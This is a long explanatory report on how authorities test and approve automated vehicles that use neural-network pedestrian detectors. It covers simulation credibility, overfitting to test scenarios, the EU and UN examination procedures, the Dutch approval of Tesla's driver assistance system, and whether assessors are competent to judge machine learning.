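The shuttle's ODD has seven conditions. If the maker divides each into four values, such as four levels of rain, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. If the track team could control the weather and staged 40 combinations a day, it would need a little over a year to stage each one once.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer tests because it only has to cover each pair of values at least once. Each of the 21 pairs of conditions has 16 pairs of values, which makes 336 in total. One test covers 21 of these, so the maker needs at least 16 tests. In practice it needs about 20, because 16 tests can cover every pair for at most five conditions with four values each.

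Pairwise testing works well for much conventional software, in which many bugs depend on one setting or on two together. A neural network may perform poorly only when three or more conditions coincide, such as dusk, drizzle and a worn road marking. Seven conditions with four values each have 2,240 three-way combinations, and 20 tests include at most 700 of them. The maker can also require every three-way combination, which takes at least 64 tests but does not guarantee that every four-way combination is tested.

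Testing each combination once is also too little. Under the earlier assumption that the detector misses one pedestrian in 25 when a low sun reflects off a wet road, one test in those conditions has a 96 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, the maker needs about 75 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. Conventional software usually does the same thing every time it is given the same settings, so one run per combination is enough, but each run with the detector involves a new image, with a different coat, posture and reflection.

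Pairwise coverage also depends on the list of conditions. If nobody listed the sun's height above the horizon, even tests of all 16,384 combinations might not include a low sun. The tests are still worth running because they can expose gross weaknesses quickly, but a reader can infer little about the detector's miss rate from a report of "100 per cent pairwise coverage".

### How a maker shows that its simulator is credible

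UN News reports that under the new UN rules, test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. The EU regulation contains criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", meaning a simulator and the models and software connected to it. The EUR-Lex text of UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance has an annex on the same subject.

The EU and UN approach assesses a simulation on five properties. Capability covers what the toolchain can represent and the risks of relying on it. Accuracy is how closely its results match measured data, and correctness is whether its code and input data are sound. Usability covers the training and experience its users need. Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the operational design domain (ODD) and the claim it is used to support. A maker must document its people and procedures as well as its software, because a good simulator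 still gives wrong results if a user enters the wrong tyre settings.

The most important step is comparing the simulator with physical tests. The shuttle's maker brakes from 30 km/h on the track, runs the same test in the simulator and compares the stopping distances. If the track gives 9.0 metres and the simulator 8.7, the simulator underestimates the stopping distance by 0.3 metres. The maker repeats this at other speeds and loads, and might find errors of up to 0.5 metres. A simulated stop 0.4 metres short of a pedestrian should then not count as a pass, because the error could be larger than the gap.

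Such a comparison supports the simulator only under conditions close to those tested. Engineers can extend a braking model from 30 to 25 km/h with some confidence because they know the physics, but they need new measurements of grip to extend it from dry asphalt to wet leaves.

Regulators are still working out parts of this scheme. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes frameworks for judging the credibility of simulation. A separate UN workshop discussed virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests in vehicle regulations generally, starting from a British and European Commission proposal based on Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open questions include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, and the qualifications that authorities and technical services need. Without an agreed safety margin,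 simulation error can pass a vehicle that would narrowly fail the physical test. *In the Driver's Seat* finds that practitioners also lack methods for determining when a simulation is fit to support a particular claim.

### Why synthetic camera images are a special problem

To validate a braking model, the maker can compare a few numbers, such as distance and deceleration. A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and nobody knows exactly which of them affect the detector's score. The renderer, the program that draws the simulated images, may produce a street that looks right to a person but has cleaner edges or smoother cloth than the real camera records. If the detector relies on those details, it will not perform on real streets as it did in simulation.

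General measures of image similarity do not solve this. A child 20 metres from the shuttle is about 53 pixels high and perhaps 20 wide, so she takes up about 1,000 of the camera image's 2 million pixels. A simulated image could match the real one almost perfectly on average and still show the child inaccurately. Learned methods can make synthetic images look more natural, for example by translating them into the style of real recordings, but such a method might also brighten a dark coat because most coats in its training data were brighter.

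A better check is to run the detector on matched encounters. The maker records 500 real encounters, rebuilds them in the simulator and compares the outcomes one by one. Suppose the detector misses ten pedestrians in the real images and ten in the simulated images, but only two are the same. The miss rate is 2 per cent in both cases, so a comparison of averages would show perfect agreement. But the simulator failed to reproduce eight of the ten real misses and produced eight that did not occur in the real images, so it would be a poor guide to which pedestrians the detector will miss.

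Lambertenghi and colleagues call the two kinds of error false confidence and false alarms. False confidence is worse for pedestrians, but false alarms also do harm if engineers retrain the detector to cope with flaws in the simulator. Training and testing with the same simulator creates a further problem, because the detector can become good at recognising that simulator's pedestrians.

### What studies of the gap have found

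Research on the gap between simulation and reality is extensive but concentrates on the wrong quantities for an approval. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications and selected 235 studies that measure or reduce this gap. About three-quarters of them try to reduce it. Of the 235, 107 compare sensor data or perception and 96 compare driving behaviour, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Eight give pass/fail or disengagement rates, which come closest to what an authority wants to know. Sixteen contain no substantive evaluation.

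Only 55 of the reviewed studies compare their results with a reference that is real throughout, from the street scene to the vehicle's controls, and 50 of those include experiments with a vehicle or other hardware. The review also cites findings that results for the same driver assistance system can differ between simulators, and that some simulators give different results when a test is repeated. A maker should therefore run important scenarios several times, preferably in more than one simulator, before treating a pass as stable.

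*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Daniel Fremont, Edward Kim and colleagues, is one of the more direct comparisons of simulation with track testing. They simulated a self-driving car's encounters with a pedestrian, then staged selected cases on a track with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were unsafe on the track, compared with 6.7 per cent of those that were safe in simulation. The simulator was quite good at finding cases worth staging, but much weaker as a substitute for the track, because about one in fifteen of its safe verdicts was wrong. Even that figure is uncertain, because there were few track runs.

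### Overfitting to known scenarios

If a maker knows the test scenarios in advance, it can improve the shuttle's results without making the street much safer. The ITF's warning about overfitting applies especially to learned components, because engineers usually respond to a failed test by adding similar images and retraining. After several rounds, the detector may recognise a child at the foot of the test facility's ramp but miss one at other ramps.

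In one test in the European Commission's amendment on valet parking, testers place the smallest relevant object within one metre of the point where a ramp reaches a constant slope. Publishing such a precise position makes results comparable between laboratories, but it also lets the maker prepare for that exact test. The Commission partly guards against this by requiring the maker to run additional scenarios from within the ODD if the authority requests them.

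A maker can overfit to a test without intending to cheat. Suppose it trains 20 versions of the detector, all with a true miss rate of 1 per cent, and tests each on the same 1,000 encounters. On average a version misses ten people, but if the errors are independent, the luckiest of the 20 will typically miss only four or five. The maker submits that version and reports a miss rate no more than half the true one. Retesting that version on a fresh set of encounters would remove the advantage.

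*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* compares scores on the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking based on simulated driving, with results from its own tests of critical configurations.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) reports significant discrepancies in the comparison and attributes them to different criteria for generating tests and assessing risk. The discrepancies show how much a good score can depend on who chose the scenarios, but they do not prove that anyone tuned a system to the leaderboard.

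Hidden tests are the obvious remedy, but they stay secret for only a few applications, because a maker that fails one learns something about it. Randomised tests stay useful for longer. The tester might fix the type of encounter, such as a person stepping out from beside a parked van, and draw the distance, walking speed, clothing and light at random on the day. If the tester records the draw, another authority can repeat the test exactly, which matters for mutual recognition. Two makers may still get draws of different difficulty, so each needs enough runs for the differences to average out. Randomised tests also cover only the types of encounter that someone programmed, and a maker with access to the scenario generator can train on its output.

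### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published the best-known comparisons with human drivers. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human benchmarks for those areas, Waymo's vehicles had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo's own staff did this analysis, but a later comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured Waymo's vehicles.

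These reductions are too large to dismiss as chance, and they show that a vehicle relying on neural networks can have a much better crash record than human drivers. They do not show whether the death rate is also lower, because 56.7 million miles is less than a fifth of the 300 million that the 3/n rule requires even with no deaths. The human benchmark is also uncertain because people do not report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many go unreported.

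The record covers the whole service, including its laser scanners, radar, maps and remote staff, so it cannot be used to work out how often a camera-based detector misses someone. It also combines successive software versions, so a dangerous change in the latest one might hardly affect the total. The four cities get very little snow, so the figures would be weak evidence for a service in a Norwegian winter.

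The main difficulty for the shuttle's maker is that a crash record of this kind comes after deployment. Even a fleet of 100 shuttles, each covering 180 km a day, would need almost 14 years to drive 56.7 million miles.

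## How an authority examines an application

The shuttle's maker now has a safety case and test results, and an approval authority has to decide whether to accept them. Under the EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles, the authority audits the company, reads the documentation, checks parts of the safety argument and tests the vehicle. The European Commission says in the recitals that it combined these methods because automated driving systems are too complex for performance tests alone.

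### The audit of the company

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its safety management system (SMS), the processes by which it manages safety from design to scrapping. Auditors check that these processes exist and that staff follow them. They examine how the manufacturer sets requirements, tests, tracks failures and releases software, and whether its functional safety and cybersecurity teams communicate. The manufacturer must also show that independent internal auditors review the processes periodically, for example every two years.

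The original text extended most of these duties to suppliers. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment widened them to any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the system. That would probably include a firm that labels images for the shuttle's detector.

The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority may check compliance at any time, and it must withdraw the certificate if it finds major breaches that the maker does not address immediately. A maker that loses its certificate, or lets it expire, may also lose the vehicle approvals that depend on it.

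Annex III of the regulation, which sets out the examination, does not list training data collection among the processes auditors must check. A thorough auditor will ask about it anyway, but may see, for example, the written procedure for photographing pedestrians at dusk without seeing any of the photographs.

### Three sets of documents

The maker's documentation has three parts. The information document briefly describes the system and becomes part of the approval. The formal documentation package describes the system in more detail and serves as the reference for the tests. The authority must keep this package available for at least ten years after production ends. The third part contains the hazard analyses and the validation plans and results. This material is confidential, so it stays with the maker, which must keep it for the same period and open it for inspection, for example at its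 engineering offices.

The third part will probably contain the results that matter most for the detector, such as its miss rate over whole encounters. An examiner can study them during a visit, but the authority has no copy to consult if a shuttle hits someone four years later.

In the formal package, the maker must list every input to the system and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. This is easy for a speed sensor, but nobody can describe how each of the millions of numbers in a camera image affects the brakes, so the maker will presumably list the camera as one input. The maker must also explain the software's outline architecture, identify the design methods and tools, and show how it arrived at the system's logic. A block diagram with a box labelled "pedestrian detector" and the name of the training software might satisfy most of these software requirements.

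Annex III does not explicitly require the maker to submit the network's weights or training data. An examiner could argue that evidence of how the maker arrived at the system's logic must include the data, since the data largely determine what a network does, but the text is unclear on this. If the system uses continuous learning, the maker must document data processing. The requirements for sensors are much more exact. The maker must state where each sensor sits, what material surrounds it and how far its angle may vary. The authority could therefore know a camera's mounting angle to within a degree without knowing whether the training images included people in dark clothing.

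### Spot checks of the argument

The authority spot-checks the safety argument rather than verifying all of it. It checks that the argument is understandable and logical, and that the maker has built the system accordingly. It also checks that the validation plans are robust enough and that the maker has completed them.

Suppose the shuttle's safety case contains 600 claims, 12 of which have inadequate evidence. An examiner who picks 30 claims at random has a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 12. If only one claim is unsound, for example because the labellers overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing, the chance is 5 per cent. An experienced examiner will do better by going straight to the most important claims, and the regulation calls for "targeted" checks.

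The examiner also has to judge the maker's acceptance criteria, which are the risk levels the maker considers low enough. A footnote in the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example. A shuttle running 12 hours a day would take almost 2,300 years to accumulate those hours, and would have to run for about 6,850 years without a death to demonstrate the rate with 95 per cent confidence. The authority therefore cannot check the figure against a record and has to assess the reasoning behind it.

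The maker may use another figure. Ciuffo and colleagues explain in their guidance for the Joint Research Centre that the regulation sets no acceptance criteria. The maker chooses the metric and the comparable transport service, and estimates that service's present risk. If no data exist on a truly comparable service, the maker need not use data on a less comparable one. The guidance describes acceptable ways to comply, so that authorities in different countries reach similar decisions, but it does not interpret the regulation's requirements for driving in normal and critical traffic.

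### Tests on the track and the road

After reading the documents, the authority has the technical service perform or witness tests on the points they raise. The tests cover selected functions on a track and the vehicle's general behaviour in real traffic. The maker may use simulation for further scenarios, but not to replace the physical tests. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and position and records them so that someone else can repeat the test.

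Some of the scenarios are as exact as the brake regulation. If a pedestrian steps into the lane, the vehicle must avoid her at least when the time to collision, her distance divided by the vehicle's speed, is greater than

v/2β + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the speed, β the maximum deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ the time the system needs to start emergency braking (0.1 seconds) and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds if the passengers wear belts). At 30 km/h this gives 0.69 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, or 7.9 metres. The rule applies only if she was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before she stepped out.

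The illustrative shuttle needs 12.9 metres to stop, so it would fail if it waited for the pedestrian to enter the lane before braking. It can pass by braking as soon as she appears at the kerb, 0.72 seconds earlier, when it is 13.9 metres away. That leaves a margin of one metre and no time for a delay in detection. The maker may use other parameters if it documents its assumptions and demonstrates that they create no unreasonable risk.

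The regulation is less strict when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The vehicle has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, so the shuttle could hit the pedestrian at 10 km/h and still comply.

A maker could try to pass such tests by setting the detector to trigger braking for almost anything. To guard against this, another test requires that the vehicle not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a small branch. The shuttle never brakes harder than 4 m/s², so it would pass this test even if it stopped for every branch on the route, and would fail only the general requirement not to disrupt traffic.

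The authority must also check scenarios that are critical for detection, and the regulation gives an "object difficult to detect" as an example. Under this clause, an examiner could dress the dummy in a dark raincoat and run the test at dusk. If the laser scanner stops the shuttle, the test looks like a success even if the detector missed the dummy, so the examiner should also ask for the detector's scores.

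### Fault injection and the decision

In fault injection, testers imitate a failure inside one unit by feeding false output signals to the rest of the system. They could switch off the shuttle's camera and check that the vehicle stops safely. A more revealing test for a learned component would be to delete a pedestrian's box from the detector's output while the camera works normally. This would show whether the laser scanner stops the shuttle after a miss, but not how often such misses occur. The testers would not first have to find a person whom the detector overlooks.

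| Step | What the examiner can see of the detector | What can stay out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| SMS audit | Procedures for developing and testing it | Whether the procedures produced a good detector |
| Formal documentation | Its inputs, outputs and place in the system | Weights, training images and labels |
| Inspection at the maker's site | Hazard analysis, validation plans and results | Flaws in material the examiner does not select |
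| Track and road tests | How the vehicle responds to the chosen targets | Misses that another sensor covers |
| Fault injection | How the vehicle copes with missing or false output | How often the detector produces it |

The technical service then reports to the authority, which makes the final judgement. The template for the test report has entries for the conditions, measurements and results of each test. The template for the certificate's annex is shorter and lists the scenarios, the reasons for choosing them and the overall results. An authority abroad that has to accept the certificate may learn, for example, that a dummy crossed in front of a shuttle, but not how close the shuttle came to hitting it. By granting approval, the authority accepts the remaining risk for the vehicle's entry into service, but the maker stays responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life.

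### What Regulation 185 changes

UN Regulation 185 keeps the main elements of this examination and gives the safety case a larger role. All the elements that UNECE lists for the regulation's counterpart, GTR 26, have some equivalent in the EU text. But Regulation 185 requires the authority to find the combined coverage of the three kinds of test sufficient, whereas the EU text requires reasonable coverage and a logical argument. The UN regulation also raises the benchmark to a competent and careful driver.

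An explicit claim that the shuttle's detector misses at most one pedestrian in 3,650 would give the examiner something definite to check. The examiner's access to the network may improve less. The regulation is largely technology neutral, so the maker will probably still decide whether to offer its training data as evidence.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The most closely watched recent approval is that of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Annex III did not apply because the system is driver assistance. It uses neural networks to perform many driving tasks. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. If they repeatedly fail to pay attention, the system temporarily locks them out.

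The Dutch RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, after a year and a half of examination. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) describes an approval under UN Regulation 171 with more than 400 requirements. But Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the system does not fully comply with that regulation, so the RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technology. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that the applicant must demonstrate at least the level of safety that the existing rules provide. The approval is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Other member states may accept it for their own roads, and the Commission can extend it to the whole EU if a committee of member states agrees.

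The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes its examination in unusual detail. The RDW made more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

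The explanation contains no incident rates or pass criteria. The RDW says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during an approval, which limits what the RDW can disclose. Outsiders cannot check either of its statements about the system's safety. In April the RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver so strictly, and in June it called the system "at least as safe".

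The RDW also reported that almost 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval without any relevant incidents. By the 3/n rule, that distance without a death would be consistent with a rate of one death every 8 million kilometres, about twenty times the American average. The record also reflects the drivers' performance as much as the system's, because a driver who brakes in time prevents the network's mistake from becoming an incident.

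The RDW published its explanation after a dispute over Tesla's figures. A Reuters investigation found that Tesla had given the RDW self-published safety statistics, which ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). The Dutch minister refused to reopen the approval, and the RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). The RDW's own tests are good evidence against the suggestion that it simply believed the company, but without the results, the tests don't resolve the researchers' criticism of the statistics.

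The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected on other grounds. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171. *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* points to two US federal investigations of the American version, one of them into cars running red lights. The RDW had already stated that the American and European versions are not comparable, but if that is true, American mileage is also not evidence for the European version.

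### How other countries responded

At a committee meeting on 5 May, Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter safety and the name of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, and the members did not vote (EV Magazine, *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*). In June the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, and later said it would run its own tests.

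Tesla then reduced how far the system may exceed the speed limit, and the RDW approved the change, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Jakobi reports that this margin now also returns to zero each time the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and that inattentive drivers get earlier warnings. Finland accepted the Dutch approval in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*). By 2 December twelve member states had done so, including Italy but not Germany.

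The committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). But Jakobi reports that, according to a letter from the Commission, everyone involved still thinks further technical changes are necessary. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

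A vote in favour would also affect other makers. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* notes that the Commission would then have to propose amendments to Regulation 171. It objects that the committee meets in private and gives outsiders no formal opportunity to comment. This objection is serious because one company's application can lead to a general rule.

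All the changes reported so far concern speed, driver attention or the product's name. Officials in Stockholm or Paris can judge these from the driver's seat, but they would need the data that the RDW examined to judge how reliably the network recognises a cyclist. The other countries have therefore improved the conditions under which people use the system, but may have added little scrutiny of the learned component.

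### The German approval of a level 3 system

The KBA approved a Mercedes-Benz system by a simpler route in December 2021, although the system lets the driver look away from the road. UN Regulation 157 already set requirements for automated lane keeping, so the KBA needed no exemption, and other countries applying the regulation had to recognise the approval without a vote.

This was possible because such systems could at first drive only slowly and away from pedestrians. Tesla's system must handle a far wider range of situations and relies on the driver to correct its mistakes. The shuttle combines the difficulties of both cases, since it meets pedestrians and has no driver, although its low speed and fixed route help.

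### Does the maker set its own test?

Critics can point out that the EU procedure leaves many decisions to the maker. The maker sets the boundaries of the ODD, chooses the acceptance criteria and the service used for comparison, and may depart from the listed scenario parameters if it justifies the departure. The examiner then checks whether the maker's argument is logical. A maker that chose a lenient benchmark could present a logical argument for a weak detector.

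Defenders of the procedure reply that no fixed test could cover such systems. They are right up to a point, since any list of scenarios short enough to run on a track would leave out most of what happens on the shuttle's street, and the maker knows its system's weaknesses best. Annex III therefore requires the maker to show that the vehicle is also safe in untested conditions.

But the reply justifies only letting the maker write the argument, not letting it choose the standard of proof or supply nearly all the evidence. The authority already chooses the test parameters, and for automated valet parking it also sets the pass and fail criteria. It could set them for the shuttle too, and run the detector on street recordings the maker has never seen. The RDW's 1,000 test runs show that an authority can gather substantial evidence of its own. If the authority also published its criteria and results,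 other countries could judge the approval without repeating the work.

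## Whether assessors are competent to judge machine learning

An examiner who spot-checks the shuttle's safety case has to recognise a weak argument about a neural network. According to UNECE, when Britain and Germany asked WP.29 in March 2025 for a working group on AI, they admitted that approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI features. Neither government gains by casting doubt on its own certificates, so the admission carries some weight. But it points to a lack of agreed criteria more than a lack of skill, since an examiner could know a great deal about neural networks and still have no agreed grounds for refusing an application.

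### What the UN working group has produced

In a November 2024 presentation, Britain's Department for Transport asked how WP.29 could help an authority that finds AI in a safety-critical system and has to decide whether the manufacturer followed appropriate processes. Canada's representative wanted any new group to concentrate on helping authorities with this decision. The United States called a full regulatory framework premature and would not support a group without a specific list of objectives.

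WP.29 set up the group anyway, and Britain, Japan and the United States now co-chair it, according to UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the group agreed to ask where and how the industry uses AI and with what benefits, what risks AI presents, and what practices are emerging to manage those risks. These three guiding questions do not cover how an examiner should judge the result.

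The April 2026 catalogue covers 23 risks across five stages of a learned component's life. The risks below come from that catalogue and the May 2026 draft reference document. The shuttle examples are invented.

| Stage | Some of the risks | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Improper definition of the intended use | The maker's definition of "pedestrian" omits people in wheelchairs |
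| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | Nobody can explain why scores fall in drizzle |
| Data | Data poisoning (tampering with the training data), distribution shift | An intruder deletes labels at a contractor's office |
| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | The tests include hardly any encounters at dusk |
| Operation | Concept drift, limited failure detection | People along the route take up a new kind of scooter |

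The catalogue gives examiners a place to start by listing, for each risk, standards that might help to manage it, such as ISO/PAS 8800. But its contents are still in dispute. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the makers' associations OICA and CLEPA submitted a list of only 14 risks, while Britain proposed adding six that concern organisations. These include poorly defined roles and competencies, and a lack of independence between a system's developers and the people who verify it. Poorly defined roles and competencies could be a problem at an approval authority as easily as at a carmaker.

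The group's first workplan allowed one year to turn the catalogue into guidance, but the work has taken longer. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which reached WP.29 in June 2026, added seven risks that span the whole life cycle, including "process drift". But by then the group had restricted the use cases to driving functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group also asked for another year in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026), which described the draft as unfinished. In July the chairs backed a rewrite to correct structural shortcomings, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Small drafting teams are now revising the introduction and two other sections, and the formal version is due in June 2027.

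Germany and Japan have come closest to supplying the standard that assessors lack. In UNECE's *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026), they suggest requirements for datasets and for defining test criteria and thresholds. If a maker had to state a threshold for its detector before testing it, an examiner would have a definite reason to refuse an application that fell short. However, the proposal would only recommend such requirements.

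In March 2026, according to UNECE, Sweden's representative supported the group's revised terms of reference but told WP.29 that, in the longer run, someone must clarify how authorities and technical services should assess the use of AI. Britain had described the same need 16 months earlier. A list of risks with matching standards does not meet it, because an examiner who knows that insufficient test coverage is a risk still has to decide how much coverage is sufficient.

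### What the law requires assessors to know

Annex 4 of UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires auditors to have the necessary technical and administrative knowledge. In particular, they must be competent in ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers insufficient performance, and be able to make the link to cybersecurity. The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles has almost the same clause and requires auditors to prove their competence with qualifications or equivalent training records.

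Neither clause mentions machine learning. Knowledge of ISO 21448 helps, because an auditor learns from it to ask what might cause a camera to misread a scene even when it has no fault. But both clauses are older than ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles, and an engineer could qualify under either without having trained a neural network. The requirement for the manufacturer's own team is broader. According to the copy of Regulation 157 published by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the manufacturer's documentation must show that specialists from every field involved contributed to the system. For a system with a learned component, those fields presumably include machine learning.

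The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets the general rules on technical services. A technical service must show that its staff have appropriate skills, specific technical knowledge and sufficient experience, and that its procedures take account of the technology's complexity. An approval authority must have "sufficient personnel". These provisions do not mention machine learning, although a strict authority could read "specific technical knowledge" as including it.

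The same regulation provides for peer evaluation. At least once every five years, a team from two other member states evaluates how an authority assesses and monitors its technical services. The team visits a technical service of its choice and can check whether the staff are competent and the test results correct, but it does not evaluate the authority's own decisions on vehicles. An authority is exempt if it designates only technical services that a national accreditation body has accredited. Years could therefore pass without any outsider checking whether the officials who approved the shuttle understood its detector.

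Paragraph 17 of UN Regulation 185 covers the competence of approval authorities. According to UNECE, Switzerland's representative asked in January 2026 whether the paragraph also applies to authorities that only receive another country's approval, and Britain's representative replied that it binds only those that grant one. The recorded exchange did not address machine learning. Britain's reading spares small countries the cost of expertise they may seldom need, but it also means that a country may have to accept the shuttle's certificate without employing anyone who could tell whether the examination was sound.

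### Measured gaps and asserted ones

Most of the evidence for a skills shortage comes from statements by informed people. The ITF found that authorities' staff must keep building their knowledge of AI, which is a challenge because the skills are now concentrated in private firms. This is plausible because an engineer who can train a perception network has many better-paid offers. But the ITF based its report on a roundtable in January 2023 and material prepared for it. It did not count the specialists at each authority or test what they could do.

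The evidence on the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is firmer. In 2023 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's defect investigators were missing their own deadlines. According to press reports, dismissals in February 2025 removed about 4 per cent of NHTSA's roughly 800 staff and fell heavily on its small office for automated vehicles. These losses of capacity are real, but they bear only indirectly on type approval because NHTSA investigates vehicles after sale. A headcount from early 2025 also does not show who works there now or how well they understand neural networks.

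Total staff numbers at the European authorities would be even less informative. Germany's KBA also keeps the national vehicle register and drivers' penalty points, and the Dutch RDW registers vehicles, so most of their employees never examine an automated driving system. Britain's VCA specialises in approvals, but its total would still include people who approve tyres and lamps. The relevant number is how many examiners at each authority have trained and tested a network themselves.

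The RDW's examination of Tesla's driver assistance system involved more than 3,000 hours of testing. That is nearly two years' work for one person, not counting the data experts who reviewed Tesla's statistics. If ten makers applied in the same year with systems of similar scope, the testing alone would occupy about 19 people full time. The case shows that one authority can carry out a large examination for a prominent applicant, but not that the RDW could carry out ten at once or that a smaller authority could manage even one.

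Authorities' contributions to the UN group are even weaker evidence of competence, because writing about AI is easier than finding a flaw in a manufacturer's dataset. The contributions do show that the authorities are working on the subject. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Discussion Topic* lists a paper on uses of AI in vehicles that the KBA submitted in January 2026 with Germany's telecommunications regulator and OICA. The VCA co-wrote the British paper on approving a driving system separately from the vehicle.

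Assessors' competence could be measured directly at fairly low cost. Testing laboratories check one another by measuring the same sample and comparing results. Authorities could do the same with a fictitious application. They could hide ten flaws in a safety case for a learned component, send it to eight authorities and count how many flaws each one finds. If most of them found the missing fault analysis but few found the contaminated test data, the results would show a gap in their competence to judge machine learning.

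### Four questions about the shuttle's detector

An auditor trained in ISO 26262 would check that the detector's test report is complete, that its version numbers match and that staff followed the procedure. Someone who has trained neural networks would ask further questions, some of which could change the verdict on the shuttle.

A competent assessor would check how many encounters each row of the results is based on. Suppose a detector missed one of 9,000 adults, one of 1,900 children and none of 60 people in wheelchairs. The wheelchair row is the weakest evidence of the three, even though its miss rate of zero looks best. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 encounters without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate as high as one in 20. A non-expert might praise the maker for including wheelchair users and not question the result.

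The expert would also ask who, or what, drew the labels. Drawing boxes by hand around 200,000 pedestrians is expensive, so a maker may have a larger neural network draw them and pay people to correct its work. These people tend to look where the boxes already are, so if the network overlooks a man crouching to tie his shoelace, he may stay unlabelled in both the training data and the test data. The detector then learns to ignore him, and the test counts this as correct. The maker could truthfully write that people had checked every label, which would satisfy an auditor checking its procedures.

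An assessor can also make a less obvious request, which is to see the networks that the maker trained but did not submit. Training usually starts from random weights, so the same procedure applied twice to the same data produces two different detectors. Suppose the maker trained five, and each missed about one person in 4,000 overall, but at dusk the best missed one in 3,000 and the worst one in 400. The submitted detector may still be good enough if fresh tests confirm its result. But the spread shows that the training data do not reliably produce a detector that works at dusk. That undermines the claim that the maker's process is sound, which an audit of its safety management system is supposed to establish.

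Finally, the network in the shuttle may not be the one the maker tested. Engineers often compress a network to run fast enough on a vehicle's computer, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The rounding changes the scores slightly, so someone who scored 0.51 may now score 0.49, below the threshold for braking. Suppose the original had no misses in 10,950 encounters, which is just enough to support the limit of one in 3,650, and the compressed version has three. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate rises to about one in 1,400, and the evidence no longer supports the limit. The documents might still describe both versions as the same detector, because nobody retrained it.

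A checklist could supply all four questions, and the UN guidance may eventually include similar ones, but the examiner would still have to judge the answers. The answer "We sampled the labels and corrected them" can describe a thorough check or an afternoon's work, and an examiner needs experience to know which follow-up question would distinguish the two.

### Buying the expertise from testing companies

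The quickest remedy is to use technical services that already employ specialists. *German Federal Motor Authority (KBA) turns to TÜV SÜD* (James, 2023) reports that in March 2023 the KBA extended its designation of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, to cover safety management systems and safety concepts under the EU regulation on driverless vehicles. TÜV SÜD can also run the physical tests and write the reports on which the KBA bases its decision. Several TÜV companies have founded a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab, to work out how to test AI systems. A testing company can spread the cost of a machine-learning specialist over many applications, and it does not have to follow public-sector pay scales.

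This only partly solves the problem. The authority still makes the final decision, so someone there has to be able to tell a good report from a poor one. Designation also does not guarantee the right skills, because the auditor clause does not require knowledge of machine learning.

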